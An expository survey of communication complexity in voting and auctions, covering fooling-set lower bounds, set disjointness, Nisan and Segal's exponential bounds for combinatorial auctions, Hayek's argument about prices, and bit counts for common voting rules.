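# How much people must communicate for a group decision: limits on voting, auctions and AI systems that aggregate preferences

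## How communication is counted in elections and auctions

Communication complexity is the branch of theoretical computer science that studies how many bits people or machines must exchange to compute an answer when each holds only part of the information. Andrew Yao founded the field in 1979 with a model of two parties who each have a private string of bits. Elections and auctions also divide information among the participants. A voter knows only her own preferences, and a bidder knows only what a radio licence would be worth to his own company, but someone has to choose one outcome for everybody. Results in the field are either upper bounds, which give a procedure that reaches a correct outcome within some number of bits, or lower bounds, which prove that no procedure can use fewer than some number.

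Asking everyone to report all their preferences is the obvious procedure, but often a bad one. As Segal (2006) explains in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, a full answer may be far too long to send, people may have to do a lot of work to find out what they prefer, and others can exploit what they reveal. Lying is a separate problem, since most of the bounds apply even to people who answer every question honestly.

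### People, a centre and a protocol

A centre must choose among m alternatives for a group of n people. Each person has private preferences, which may be a ranking of the alternatives or a valuation (a number for what each one is worth to her). The centre follows a protocol, a rule that uses all earlier answers to decide whom to ask next and what to ask, until the answers determine the outcome. Everyone knows the protocol in advance, and a person's reply can depend only on her own preferences and the messages so far. The model does not count time spent on calculation.

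Segal's smallest example has one object and two people, each of whom values it at 0, 1, 2 or 3. The object should go to whoever values it more, and in a tie either may have it. If both announce their values, each sends 2 bits, for a total of 4. If only the first person announces a value and the second, who then knows both, names the winner, they need 3 bits. An ascending auction, in which the two take turns to call "raise" or "stop", takes between 1 and 3 bits. In the best method, the first person reveals only whether the value is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3). After "low", the second person takes the object unless her own value is 0. After "high", she leaves it unless her own value is 3. This method takes 2 bits and gives a correct result in all sixteen cases. One bit cannot be enough, because only one person would have spoken, and a person with a value of 1 should win if the other's value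 is 0 but lose if it is 3.

A protocol is normally judged by its worst case, the largest number of bits it takes over all possible preferences. The communication complexity of a problem is the smallest worst case among protocols that always solve it, here 2 bits. The auction can take 3 bits, so it is a poor choice by this standard. Comparing averages can reverse that ranking. If all sixteen cases are equally likely, the auction averages 2.125 bits, still slightly more than 2. But if each person independently has a value of 0 nine times in ten, with the other values equally likely, the auction usually stops at the first call and averages about 1.1 bits. An average-case result therefore depends on an assumption about how preferences are distributed. A worst-case result needs no such assumption, but it can overstate how much communication is usually needed.

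Back-and-forth communication can save far more than a bit or two. Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, gives a problem that can be restated as a party with b guests and a public list of who knows whom. Alice holds a group of guests who all know one another, Bob holds a group of mutual strangers, and they must find out whether the groups share a guest. They can share at most one. If Alice may send only a single message, she needs a number of bits proportional to b. In a conversation, she can instead name a member of her group who knows fewer than half of the remaining guests. If that guest is not in Bob's group, they strike out everyone the guest does not know, which removes at least half of the list, because none of those people can be in Alice's group. If Alice has no such member, Bob names a member of his group who knows at least half of the remaining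 guests. If that guest is not in Alice's group, they strike out the guest's acquaintances, who cannot be in Bob's group. When neither can name anyone, the groups share no one. For a million guests, the conversation takes fewer than a thousand bits.

### Four measures that are easy to confuse

Research on voting usually counts only the bits that voters send. De Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026) justify this in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* on the grounds that the centre is typically a computer, so its messages burden nobody, whereas tired voters may answer carelessly or give up. (Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices.) This convention ignores the effort of reading, which matters little with five candidates but much more with five thousand proposals. Segal also describes a stricter measure of each person's burden, which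 counts the messages she has to observe as well as those she sends.

Even when counting only the bits sent, "how much people have to communicate" can refer to four different quantities. Their values for an election with 1,000 people and 20 alternatives are below.

| Procedure | People asked | Questions each | Bits each | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone names a favourite | 1,000 | 1 | 4.3 | 4,300 |
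| Everyone fills in a full ranking | 1,000 | 1 | 61 | 61,000 |
| Everyone ranks by comparing pairs | 1,000 | 62 at best | 62 at best | 62,000 |
| A random 100 people fill in a full ranking | 100 | 1 | 61 | 6,100 |

Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, use the classical measure, total bits. They take each voting rule as given and ask how many bits it takes to find the winner. Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, count bits per person instead. They let the designer choose both the ballot and the rule, and ask how good the outcome can be for a given number of bits per person. Both papers use the term "communication complexity", but their figures can't be compared without converting one measure to the other.

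The number of bits in an answer is the base-2 logarithm of the number of answers the person could have given. Naming a favourite among m alternatives takes log₂ m bits, and ranking them all takes log₂(m!) bits, because there are m! possible orders. The number of bits need not be whole, because Mandal and colleagues mean it as a rough measure of mental burden rather than of data transmitted.

The number of questions is a different measure from the number of bits. A pairwise comparison, "do you prefer A or B?", yields at most one bit, while the single question "rank these twenty" can yield about 61 bits. Answers with the same number of bits can also take different amounts of effort. Segal points out that a bidder may find it easier to tell whether a value is above or below 1.5 than whether it is odd or even, although each reply is one bit.

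Sampling reduces the number of people who must answer. A random sample of about a thousand people will usually estimate the share who prefer A to B to within about three percentage points, whether the population is a town or a large country. But it cannot guarantee the correct winner of an election decided by one ballot. The centre can therefore use sampling to reduce communication only if it accepts some chance of error, or an outcome that is merely close to the best.

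### Growth notation

Most theorems describe how the number of bits grows with the number of alternatives, m, in a notation that ignores constant factors. O(m) means that for large m the number of bits is at most some fixed multiple of m. Ω(m) (omega) means it is at least some fixed multiple of m, and Θ(m) (theta) means both, so the growth rate is settled. A full ranking, for example, carries Θ(m log m) bits. At m = 20, m log₂ m is about 86, while a ranking actually carries about 61 bits, a difference the notation ignores. The notation is therefore useful for comparing two procedures on large problems, but not for estimating the length of a particular ballot.

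The amount of communication needed often grows at one of three rates. If it grows logarithmically, it rises by a fixed amount each time the problem doubles in size. If it grows polynomially, as m or m² does, each doubling multiplies it by at most a roughly constant factor. If it grows exponentially, it at least doubles with every item or every few items added, and soon exceeds what a person or computer could send.

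### Proving that no protocol can do better

A lower bound must hold for every possible protocol. A simple example shows the standard technique for proving one. Suppose Alice and Bob have each answered the same b yes-or-no questions and want to know whether all their answers agree. Each person's answers form a string of b bits, so they need to check whether the two strings are equal.

If a protocol always finishes within c bits, it has at most 2^c possible transcripts, where a transcript is the full record of the messages. There are 2^b cases in which Alice and Bob hold the same b-bit string. If c is smaller than b, two of these cases must share a transcript, say the one where both hold x and the one where both hold y. If Alice instead holds x and Bob holds y, then at each of her turns Alice sees the messages she would have seen had both held x, so she sends the same reply. Bob likewise replies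 as he would had both held y. The protocol therefore produces the shared transcript again and wrongly outputs "equal". So c must be at least b. This bound is nearly exact, because Alice can send her whole string and Bob can announce the result, using b + 1 bits in total.

The 2^b matching pairs are a fooling set. In De Panafieu and colleagues' version for elections, a fooling set is a collection of profiles (complete lists of every voter's ranking) that all have the same winner. For any two profiles in the set, some way of combining some voters' rankings from one with the remaining voters' rankings from the other gives a different winner. No correct protocol can give two such profiles the same transcript, so the voters must send at least log₂ of the number of profiles in the set, measured in bits. Finding a large fooling set is the hard part for any real voting rule.

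### Random choices and checkable proofs

The protocols so far are deterministic, meaning that a person's preferences and the earlier messages determine each reply. In a randomised protocol, people may also toss coins to choose their replies, and the protocol must give the right answer with at least some fixed probability, such as two thirds, whatever people's preferences are.

Shared randomness greatly reduces the communication needed for the equality problem. Let Alice and Bob share a random selection of positions in their strings. Each counts the 1s in those positions, and Alice sends one bit to tell Bob whether her count is odd or even. The parities always match if the strings are equal, and differ half the time if they are not. Twenty such rounds leave less than one chance in a million of missing a difference and use about twenty bits, regardless of b. This method requires coins that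 both can see. Roughgarden shows that with private coins, Alice and Bob can do the same job for an extra O(log b) bits by agreeing in advance on a short list of random strings and sending only the number of the one they use.

In a nondeterministic protocol, an oracle who knows everybody's preferences tries to convince an outsider that a certain outcome is right. Despite the name, the protocol involves no randomness. The oracle posts a message, and each person accepts or rejects it by looking only at her own preferences. The amount of communication is the length of the message. No election works like this, and Segal concedes that the scenario is unrealistic. It is useful because verifying an outcome never takes more communication than finding one, since the oracle could always post the transcript of an ordinary protocol. A lower bound on verification is therefore also a lower bound on every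 deterministic protocol. Conitzer and Sandholm's lower bounds for voting rules hold even for nondeterministic protocols, while their upper bounds come from deterministic ones. Economists had an example of verification long before, in the posted prices of a market. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) builds its theorem on allocating goods around this example.

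### Set disjointness

Suppose two colleagues each have a list of dates that suit them, out of b possible dates, and want to know whether any date suits both. This problem is called set disjointness. Roughgarden advises anyone who remembers only one result from communication complexity to remember how hard this problem is.

A fooling set proves that the colleagues need at least b bits if they don't use randomness. Each set S of dates gives one pair of inputs, in which Alice has S and Bob has all the remaining dates. There are 2^b such pairs, and Alice and Bob have no date in common in any of them. For any two different sets S and T, some date belongs to only one of them, say S. If Alice has S and Bob has the complement of T, they both have that date, so the answer changes.

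Bala Kalyanasundaram and Georg Schnitger, and then Alexander Razborov with a simpler proof, showed in 1992 that the colleagues still need Ω(b) bits even if they use a randomised protocol. Yao had shown that if there is a random mixture of cases on which every deterministic protocol using a given number of bits errs too often, then no randomised protocol using that many bits is reliable on all cases. The proof therefore needs a mixture that is hard for deterministic protocols. Purely random sets are too easy, because with 20 dates they are disjoint only about three times in a thousand, and answering "there is a common date" without any communication is almost always right. In Razborov's mixture, each person has exactly a quarter of the dates, and the sets are disjoint three times in four and otherwise share exactly one date.

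The two sets in that mixture have to depend on each other, because independent sets require much less communication. László Babai, Peter Frankl and Janos Simon proved in 1986 that when the sets are independent, about √b bits are enough to be right most of the time, up to a logarithmic factor that was removed in 2015. *Communication Complexity of Disjointness under Product Distributions* (Hunter, Milojević and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof and a better account of how the number of bits rises as the permitted error shrinks. It also shows that if one person's set carries at most I bits of information about the other's, the communication needed for a fixed error rate is O(√(b(I + 1))), which rises to order b as I approaches b. With 10,000 dates, independence reduces the communication from roughly 10,000 bits to roughly 100, ignoring constants.

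Researchers mostly use disjointness to prove that other problems are hard. For a problem about preferences, they construct the preferences from two sets so that any solution would reveal whether the sets overlap. *On The Communication Complexity of Finding an (Approximate) Stable Marriage* (2014) does this for stable matching, the task of pairing people off so that no two would rather leave their partners for each other. Proofs about auctions need a version for n people, in which either no two people share an element or all of them share one. That version takes Ω(b/n) bits, and randomness does not help there either.

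### From 61 bits to a billion numbers

A valuation can be any real number, and a real number may have infinitely many digits, so sending one exactly can take infinitely many bits. Economists have often counted the real numbers sent instead. That count means little without a further restriction, because two numbers can be sent as one by interleaving their digits, so that 0.123 and 0.456 become 0.142536. Nisan and Segal prevent this by requiring that a small error in a message cause only a comparably small error in its meaning. The numbers can then be rounded and counted in bits. A number between 0 and 1, rounded to the nearest thousandth, takes about ten bits.

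How much people must communicate depends more on what they have to describe than on the units used to count it. Twenty alternatives can be ranked in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, but a voter can specify one ranking with about 61 bits, which fit in eight bytes. A twenty-first alternative adds fewer than five bits. In a combinatorial auction, a bidder may value a bundle of items at more or less than the sum of its parts, so a full valuation needs a separate number for each of the 2^L − 1 possible bundles of L items. Nisan and Segal take L = 30, which gives 1,073,741,823 numbers. A bidder who named one number per second without stopping would need about 34 years, and a thirty-first item would increase that to about 68.

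## The communication needed to allocate goods efficiently, 1945–2006

Economists argued about how much people must communicate long before anyone measured it in bits. In the first half of the twentieth century, they disputed whether a central planner could run an economy as well as a market does. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the planner's real difficulty is collecting the information. Efficient production depends largely on facts that are local and soon out of date, such as which machine is idle or which steamer is about to sail half empty. Statistics cannot convey these facts to the planner, because statisticians have to lump together goods that differ in location and quality.

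In Hayek's account, prices avoid this problem with very few messages. Suppose tin becomes scarcer because a source of supply has gone or someone has found a new use for it. The price rises and the users of tin economise. They don't need to know which happened, and most never find out. Hayek called this the "economy of knowledge" of the price system. But he compared markets with only one rival, a central board that gathers all the information and then issues orders. About other rivals he remarked only that "nobody has yet succeeded in designing an alternative system" with the same advantages. This described what people had invented by 1945 and left open whether a better system was possible.

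### Counting the numbers in a market

To compare markets with every possible alternative, economists needed a model that covered them all. Leonid Hurwicz supplied one in 1960, which includes markets and central planning as special cases. It is close to the model that Yao introduced into computer science in 1979, except that the messages can be real numbers.

Suppose an economy has n people and L divisible goods, such as flour and cloth, and everyone starts with some of each. Preferences are convex, which roughly means that people like a mixture at least as much as the extremes. An imaginary auctioneer announces a price for each good and a bundle for each person, and each person checks that she could not afford anything she likes better. If everyone confirms this, the allocation is Pareto efficient, which means nobody can gain without someone else losing.

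With n people and L goods, the auctioneer must announce L − 1 prices, since only relative prices matter. Each person's bundle consists of L quantities, but their budget determines one of them from the rest. The last person receives what the others leave, which leaves (n − 1)(L − 1) quantities to communicate. Together, the prices and quantities make n(L − 1) numbers. For 1,000 people and 50 goods, that is 49,000 numbers, or 49 per person. Describing one person's preferences over all mixtures of the goods could take infinitely many numbers.

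Mount and Reiter (1974) proved in *The Informational Size of Message Spaces* that no mechanism with a smaller set of possible messages can achieve Pareto efficiency in all such economies, provided the messages satisfy a continuity condition. Hurwicz reached a similar result independently. Both proofs needed only a simple family of economies, in which each person spends a fixed share of her budget on each good. Each person's shares add up to one, so L − 1 of them can vary freely, which gives n(L − 1) free numbers for the whole economy. No two of these economies have the same equilibrium, so the family works like a continuous version of a fooling set.

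This was the first precise version of Hayek's claim, but it was limited. The theorem requires an explicit assumption that rules out some outcomes, because giving everything to one person is Pareto efficient and takes no communication. It also measures only what the auctioneer must announce to confirm an equilibrium, and does not cover how she would find the right prices.

### Items that cannot be divided

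The method failed for goods such as radio licences. Suppose a government has two licences. Alice values the pair at 3 million but a single licence at nothing. Bob values either licence at 2 million and gains nothing from a second. The efficient outcome is for Alice to get both, since 3 million is more than 2 million. But Bob will stay out only if each licence costs at least 2 million, and Alice won't pay 4 million for the pair, so no price per licence leads to that outcome.

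Prices for bundles can restore the equilibrium if they differ between bidders, but this requires a longer list of prices. Suppose the government charges either bidder 3 million for the pair of licences, but charges Alice 1 million and Bob 2 million for a single licence. Alice is then content to buy both licences, Bob is content to buy none, and the government could not collect more than 3 million from any other division.

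The continuity condition caused trouble too. Economists had imposed it to stop anyone from packing many numbers into one, but it also rules out abrupt changes in the allocation, which occur when one bidder's value for an indivisible object overtakes another's. Segal's example has one object and two people with values between 0 and 1. The first can announce her value and the second can then name the winner, which takes one real number and one bit. The continuity condition forbids this protocol and would require two real numbers. Nisan and Segal replaced the condition with a rule about small errors that permits the protocol.

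### Every efficient protocol reveals prices

Economists already had two theorems about prices and efficiency. The first is that any allocation supported by market prices is efficient. The second is that, if preferences are convex, anyone who knows everybody's preferences can construct prices that support an efficient allocation. Neither theorem shows that a group needs prices to allocate goods efficiently. Someone who already knows all the preferences can impose the best allocation directly, and a clever protocol could conceivably find it without producing any price information.

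Nisan and Segal proved that this is impossible when people can compensate one another with money, so that efficiency means the largest total welfare. Write v_i(a) for the value of alternative a to person i, and p_i(a) for the price she would face for it. These prices support a proposed alternative a* if two conditions hold for every other alternative b:

- v_i(a*) − p_i(a*) ≥ v_i(b) − p_i(b) for every person i, so nobody would rather buy b;
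- the sum of all the p_i(a*) is at least the sum of all the p_i(b), so a seller would not rather sell b.

Adding up these inequalities shows that a* gives at least as much welfare as b. Supporting prices are therefore a proof of efficiency. Conversely, the theorem shows that if a protocol always finds a welfare-maximising alternative, anyone who knows the protocol and reads the transcript can work out prices that support that alternative.

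To prove this, suppose the transcript ends with a*. For each alternative b, let p_i(b) be the most person i could gain by moving from a* to b, over all valuations consistent with her messages. The price of a* is then 0, and her gain from moving to b is at most p_i(b), so the first condition holds. Now fix b and suppose each person has the valuation, among those consistent with her messages, that makes this gain largest. Everyone could still have sent the same messages, so the protocol would still choose a*, and a* must be efficient because the protocol is always correct. The gains from moving to b, which now equal the prices, therefore add up to at most 0, which is the second condition.

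The two-bit method for selling one object to two people with values of 0, 1, 2 or 3 illustrates this. The first person says "low" or "high" and the second names the winner, so neither mentions a price. But if the first says "low" and the second takes the object, the first values it at 1 or less and the second at 1 or more, so a price of 1 suits both. The other three transcripts likewise reveal prices of 0, 2 and 3. This also gives a new proof that one bit is too few. When both people have the same value, only that value can be the price, so a protocol needs at least four transcripts, and one bit allows only two.

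The theorem applies even if nobody pays these prices and everyone is honest. Making honesty worthwhile is a separate problem that supporting prices don't necessarily solve, and it can require more communication.

### The exponential bound for two bidders

In a combinatorial auction, the supporting prices may have to cover every bundle of items, so the theorem suggests that allocating the items efficiently will take a lot of communication. *The Communication Complexity of Efficient Allocation Problems*, an early draft of Nisan and Segal's paper (2002), derived the amount of communication required directly from a fooling set. The argument below uses only valuations of 0 and 1.

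Suppose there are two bidders and L items, where L is even. Each bidder values any bundle of fewer than L/2 items at 0 and any bundle of more than L/2 items at 1. Each bundle of exactly L/2 items may be worth 0 or 1, regardless of the values of the others. There are C(L, L/2) such bundles, the number of ways to choose L/2 items out of L, so each bidder has 2^C(L, L/2) possible valuations. The auctioneer may know in advance that the valuations take this form, which can only make her job easier.

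Pair each valuation v with its dual v*, defined by

v*(S) = 1 − v(all the items outside S).

The dual belongs to the same family. If S is small, the items outside it make a large bundle, so v*(S) = 1 − 1 = 0, and if S is large, v*(S) = 1 − 0 = 1. Suppose the first bidder has valuation v and receives S, while the second has valuation v* and receives the rest. Their total welfare is v(S) + 1 − v(S) = 1 however the items are divided, so every division is efficient.

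Suppose an efficient protocol produces the same transcript for (v, v*) and (w, w*), where v and w are different valuations. By the argument used for the equality problem, it must also produce that transcript for the mixed pairs (v, w*) and (w, v*). The first bidder therefore receives the same bundle S in all four cases.

Since v and w differ, they assign different values to some half-sized bundle T. We can label them so that v(T) = 1 and w(T) = 0. For the pair (v, w*), giving T to the first bidder yields v(T) + 1 − w(T) = 2, the largest total possible. If the protocol is efficient, its bundle S must also yield 2, so v(S) = 1 and w(S) = 0. But for the pair (w, v*), the same S yields w(S) + 1 − v(S) = 0, while giving all the items to one bidder would yield 1. The protocol therefore cannot be efficient.

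Each of the 2^C(L, L/2) valuations therefore needs its own transcript, so the bidders must send at least C(L, L/2) bits in the worst case. The table shows how long sending these bits would take at the typing speed Nisan and Segal assume, 200 keystrokes a minute with 8 bits per keystroke.

| Items | Bits needed, at least | Typing time without a break |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | under a second |
| 20 | 184,756 | about 2 hours |
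| 30 | 155,117,520 | 67 days |
| 40 | 137,846,528,820 | 164 years |

The bound in the published paper is slightly higher because Nisan and Segal count every 0–1 valuation in which adding items never lowers a bundle's value. For four items there are 167 such valuations, so the bound is 8 bits instead of 6.

For 30 items, a computer can send the 155 million bits, about 19 megabytes, in seconds. But the bidding company first has to decide which of 155 million bundles would be good enough, and no company can do that one bundle at a time. For 100 items, the bound is about 10²⁹ bits, which is more than computers can send.

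If bundles can have any value, and not just 0 or 1, the same pairing gives a lower bound on how many real numbers the bidders must communicate. The dual of v then assigns each bundle S the value v(all items) − v(the items outside S), and the only prices that support an outcome for such a pair are the first bidder's own values. An efficient protocol must therefore be able to reveal any list of 2^L − 1 prices, one for each nonempty bundle. No protocol can use fewer numbers in the worst case, and two bidders can match this bound if one reports a complete valuation and the other chooses the best division.

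### Settling for less

An auctioneer might aim not for perfect efficiency but only to do better than the simplest sale, in which all the items go as one lot to the highest bidder. With n bidders, that sale always achieves at least 1/n of the greatest possible welfare (half with two bidders), because no bidder values his share of the best allocation more than the winner values the whole lot.

The proof above also covers protocols that guarantee more than half of the maximum value. Such a protocol must find a division worth 2 whenever one exists, and the proof relies only on that property. So with two bidders, guaranteeing any improvement on selling everything as one lot takes at least C(L, L/2) bits. This is much more discouraging than a bound that applies only to finding the best division.

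Nisan and Segal prove that with n bidders and L items, guaranteeing more than 1/n of the maximum welfare takes at least ln 2 · exp(L/(2n²) − 2 ln n) bits. This bound is exponential in L only when items far outnumber bidders. With ten bidders, it is about 1 bit for 1,000 items and 3.4 million bits for 4,000. When there are many bidders relative to items, some simple protocols guarantee more welfare than selling everything as a single lot, but the share they guarantee still shrinks towards zero as the auction grows.

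The valuations in the proof are also rather odd, since one extra item can turn a worthless bundle into a perfect one. Many real bidders have diminishing returns, so an item adds less to a large bundle than to a small one. (Computer scientists call such valuations submodular.) Even with these valuations, exact efficiency requires exponential communication. In Nisan and Segal's construction, each item adds 2/L to a bundle's value until the bundle approaches half of the L items, and every bundle of more than half is worth 1. A half-sized bundle is worth either 1 or 1 − 1/L. These valuations satisfy diminishing returns, but the small differences among half-sized bundles hold almost as much information as before. To guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/(2L) of the best welfare, the bidders must send at least C(L, L/2) − 1 bits. With 30 items, guaranteeing more than about 98.3% of the best welfare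 requires at least 155 million bits.

This result does not rule out a protocol that reaches, say, 60% efficiency with little communication, and later research on approximate auctions studied how efficient a practical protocol can be. Exact efficiency becomes practical under a stronger condition, gross substitutes, which means that raising the price of one item never reduces a bidder's demand for another. One price per item is then enough, and Nisan and Segal give a protocol that gets as close to full efficiency as desired with polynomial communication.

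The results so far concern the worst case, but Nisan and Segal show that for some probability distributions over valuations, even the expected number of bits needed to beat the single lot's 1/n share of expected welfare is exponential. The bidders' valuations are not independent in those distributions. With two independent bidders, there are still distributions for which 99.5% efficiency on average takes exponential communication. Nisan and Segal don't claim that any of these distributions is realistic. They conclude that anyone who proposes an auction design should have to specify the preferences for which it works, which seems fair, since no design can work for all of them.

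### Asking what bidders would buy

Auction designers had hoped to avoid long reports by quoting prices and asking each bidder which bundle he would buy. This question is called a demand query, and an ascending auction is a series of them. Supporting prices are enough to prove that an allocation is efficient, but Nisan and Segal (2004), in *Exponential Communication Inefficiency of Demand Queries*, showed that demand queries are not enough to find an efficient allocation, even if the auctioneer can quote a separate price for every bundle.

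Their example again uses two bidders and valuations of 0 and 1, but now everyone knows that each bidder is satisfied with more than half of the even splits of the items. At least one split must therefore satisfy both bidders, and the task is to find one.

A quick protocol divides the list of even splits into two halves and asks each bidder how many splits in each half would satisfy him. In at least one half, the two bidders' counts add to more than the number of splits in that half, so at least one of those splits satisfies both. The auctioneer keeps that half and repeats the procedure until one split is left. For 30 items this takes 28 rounds and fewer than 3,000 bits, and a more sophisticated protocol needs fewer than 150 bits. With demand queries alone, the auctioneer may have to ask more than 77 million questions.

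To see why, imagine an opponent who makes up the bidders' answers as the auction proceeds. The opponent starts with every split on both bidders' lists of satisfactory splits. Whenever one bidder's answer names an even split, the opponent crosses it off the other bidder's list, so each question removes at most one split from one list. Until the number of questions reaches about half the number of splits, both lists can still contain more than half of all the splits, as required, yet no split named so far satisfies both bidders. If the auctioneer guesses a split, the opponent can cross that off too.

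The number of bits sent is a poor measure of a bidder's effort here. The quick protocol sends few bits, but it first asks a bidder to count the satisfactory splits among some 78 million, which no person could do. People at least know how to answer "What would you buy at these prices?" The example therefore shows that price questions can be a terrible way to search, but it doesn't offer human bidders a better one.

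The exponential cost also depends on how the bidders' preferences combine. If the two bidders' satisfactory splits are independent and random, an auctioneer who proposes splits one after another needs at most eight queries on average, regardless of the number of items. The cost is exponential when only two splits satisfy both bidders. Nisan and Segal left open whether some other limited set of questions could work for every kind of valuation.

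### From prices to budget sets

Many group decisions involve no money. Schools assign places to pupils without selling them, and a fair division may require that nobody envy anyone else's share. Segal (2007), in *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets*, extended the theorem about prices to such cases by replacing each person's price list with a budget set, which is a subset of the alternatives. An oracle proposes one alternative and gives each person a budget set. Each person then confirms that her set contains nothing she prefers to the proposal. For a shopper, the budget set is all the baskets she can afford.

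Segal showed that every protocol for achieving a goal must reveal supporting budget sets exactly when the goal has a property called intersection monotonicity. Suppose the centre has learned enough about people's preferences to be sure that alternative x is a correct choice. It can then list, for each person, the alternatives that are certainly no better for her than x. The goal is intersection monotonic if these lists alone are always enough to prove that x is correct. Exact and approximate Pareto efficiency, envy-free division and stable matching all have this property.

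Some sensible goals lack the property. Suppose a cook wants to serve a guest one of three dishes, and any dish is acceptable if the guest likes it at least as much as one of the other two. The guest can say, "the soup will do". The cook then knows that soup is a correct choice, but not which of the other dishes, the fish or the stew, the guest likes no better than soup. Budget sets could also have shown that soup was a correct choice, but they would have revealed more than the cook needed to know. Other goals conflict with people's preferences, such as giving an object to the person who values it less. Prices cannot verify that such a goal has been met, because someone who is willing to buy at a given price would still be willing if she valued the object more.

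Even when a protocol must reveal budget sets, they need not be large. A person reveals more by confirming that a proposal is her best option in a large set than in a small one. Segal therefore takes any supporting budget sets and shrinks them, one person at a time, as far as possible while still proving the proposal correct. For divisible goods with smooth convex preferences, this procedure yields ordinary market prices, the same for everyone. For indivisible items and money, it yields a separate list of bundle prices for each person.

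When the task is to match workers with firms, each possible pair outside the proposed match goes into either the worker's budget set or the firm's. With 20 firms and 100 workers, an oracle can describe a stable matching and its budget sets in about 2,400 bits, whereas a single firm would need about 10³² bits to rank all the teams it could hire. If firms treat workers as substitutes for one another, the standard procedure of proposals and rejections can find a stable matching with at most about 66,000 bits.

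### How much of Hayek's claim survives

Hayek was right that efficient coordination depends on the information in prices, though his own argument could not fully establish this because he considered only one alternative to the market. He was also right to treat the problem as one of knowledge. Segal finds it striking that, even when everyone is honest, confirming a good outcome reveals the least information when each person pursues her own interest within a budget set.

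But the theorem does not by itself favor markets, because a planning board that collects everyone's complete preferences can also calculate supporting prices. Hayek's case against such a board depends on prices being much shorter than the knowledge they replace, which is true for divisible goods and convex preferences. When items are indivisible and complement one another, the list of prices can be as long as a bidder's full valuation, in which case prices save no communication.

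Hayek was also describing a process, in which the effects of a tin shortage spread through a market and people adjust step by step. The theorems about supporting prices describe only the end of that process. Segal notes that finding an outcome can take exponentially more communication than verifying it, although the gap is small in some important cases, including markets in which goods are substitutes. Hayek never claimed that the adjustments were perfect, and thought it marvel enough that people moved in the right direction.

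A group may not need prices if it accepts a choice that is efficient most of the time. Segal considers two people choosing among a great many alternatives, each of which satisfies each person with the same small probability, independently of the rest. Suppose there are a trillion alternatives and each person finds about 10,000 of them satisfactory. Almost certainly, no alternative satisfies both, so one person can simply pick something she likes. This takes 40 bits and is efficient about 9,999 times in 10,000. Proving that the choice is efficient would require revealing supporting prices, which would take about 14,000 bits. Segal connects this with the economist Ronald Coase's explanation that firms exist because a manager can make decisions without anyone having to discover prices.

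All of these results assume that people know their own preferences and that those preferences don't depend on information only others have. Hayek's examples often concern facts rather than preferences, and prices can fail to convey facts even when the market is in equilibrium. In an example that Segal takes from Joan Feigenbaum and colleagues, two traders each see the result of a different coin toss, and a security pays 1 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. Each trader thinks the chance of a match is 1/2, so both are content to trade at a price of 1/2. Together they know what the security is worth, but the price reveals none of this information. Either trader could work out the security's value from a single bit sent by the other.

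## How many bits each voting rule needs, 2002–2026

Most elections involve no money, so the voting rule determines what people have to reveal. Plurality, the simplest common rule, elects the alternative with the most first choices and ignores the rest of each voter's ranking. Other rules use more of the ranking, and the obvious way to run them is to ask every voter to rank all m alternatives. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm asked in *Vote Elicitation* (2002) whether an organiser could stop asking sooner. Under plurality, if 60 of 100 voters have named the same favourite, the organiser doesn't need to ask the other 40.

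But choosing whom to ask can be hard even for an organiser who has guessed every vote correctly and only wants to confirm the result. The paper considers approval voting, in which each voter marks the alternatives she finds acceptable and the one with the most marks wins, and the Borda count, which, with m alternatives, gives m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place and so on down to 0. For both rules, deciding whether the votes of some group of a given size could settle the election is NP-complete, so computer scientists expect no fast general method. A later paper by Conitzer and Sandholm measures communication in bits and leaves computing time aside.

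### From one name to a full ranking

The later paper, from a 2005 conference, covers eleven rules. Conitzer and Sandholm found matching upper and lower bounds for all of them except instant-runoff voting and one other. The table includes the 2026 result for instant-runoff voting. Its last column gives each formula's value per voter for 1,024 alternatives, ignoring constant factors.

| Rule | Total bits grow like | Formula per voter, m = 1,024 |
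|---|---|---|
| Plurality | n log m | 10 |
| Instant-runoff voting | n(log m)² | 100 |
| Approval, Bucklin, knockout tournament | nm | 1,024 |
| Borda, Copeland, ranked pairs | nm log m | 10,240 |

A knockout tournament holds majority votes between two alternatives at a time and drops the loser. With 16 alternatives it takes 15 votes, so each voter sends 15 bits, whereas a full ranking takes 44.

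Bucklin's rule elects the alternative that more than half the voters rank among their top r choices, using the smallest r for which such an alternative exists. Conitzer and Sandholm found a method that uses fewer bits than having voters reveal their rankings one place at a time. With 16 alternatives, each voter first marks which ones are in her top eight, using 16 bits. If some alternative is in the top eight of more than half the voters, each voter then marks which of her eight are in her top four. If not, she marks which of the other eight are in her top twelve. Each round halves the number of alternatives she has to sort, so the total is 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 30 bits per voter. With m alternatives, the total stays below 2m bits per voter.

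Copeland's rule compares every two alternatives by majority vote and elects the one that wins the most contests. An alternative that beats every other is called a Condorcet winner, and rules that always elect it when it exists are Condorcet-consistent. Finding a Condorcet winner takes fairly little communication. The voters can hold a knockout tournament and then match the champion against the alternatives it has not met, which takes 26 bits per voter with 16 alternatives. But majorities can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Copeland's rule must still choose a winner then, and in the worst case it needs nearly all the information in the voters' rankings. So does ranked pairs, which accepts majority results from the most lopsided to the closest and skips any that contradict the ones already accepted.

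### Why Borda needs so much of the ballot

A fooling-set argument gives the bound for Borda. If the voters are split into pairs whose members have exactly opposite rankings, every alternative gets a total of m − 1 points from each pair, so all the alternatives tie. If ties go to A, then A wins in every such profile. There are (m!)^(n/2) of these profiles, because each pair can use any of the m! rankings.

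Take two of these profiles that differ in how some pair, say Ann and Bob, votes. In the first, Ann ranks A over B over C and Bob ranks C over B over A. In the second, Ann ranks B over A over C and Bob ranks C over A over B. If Ann votes as in the second profile and Bob as in the first, they give B 3 points, C 2 and A 1, so A loses. In the opposite mixture they give A 3 points and A still wins, but a fooling set needs only one of the two mixtures to have a different winner.

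Compared with the tie, each alternative loses as much in one mixture as it gains in the other. Within each mixture, the gains and losses of all the alternatives add up to zero. So if A wins in one mixture, it is below average in the other, and another alternative beats it there.

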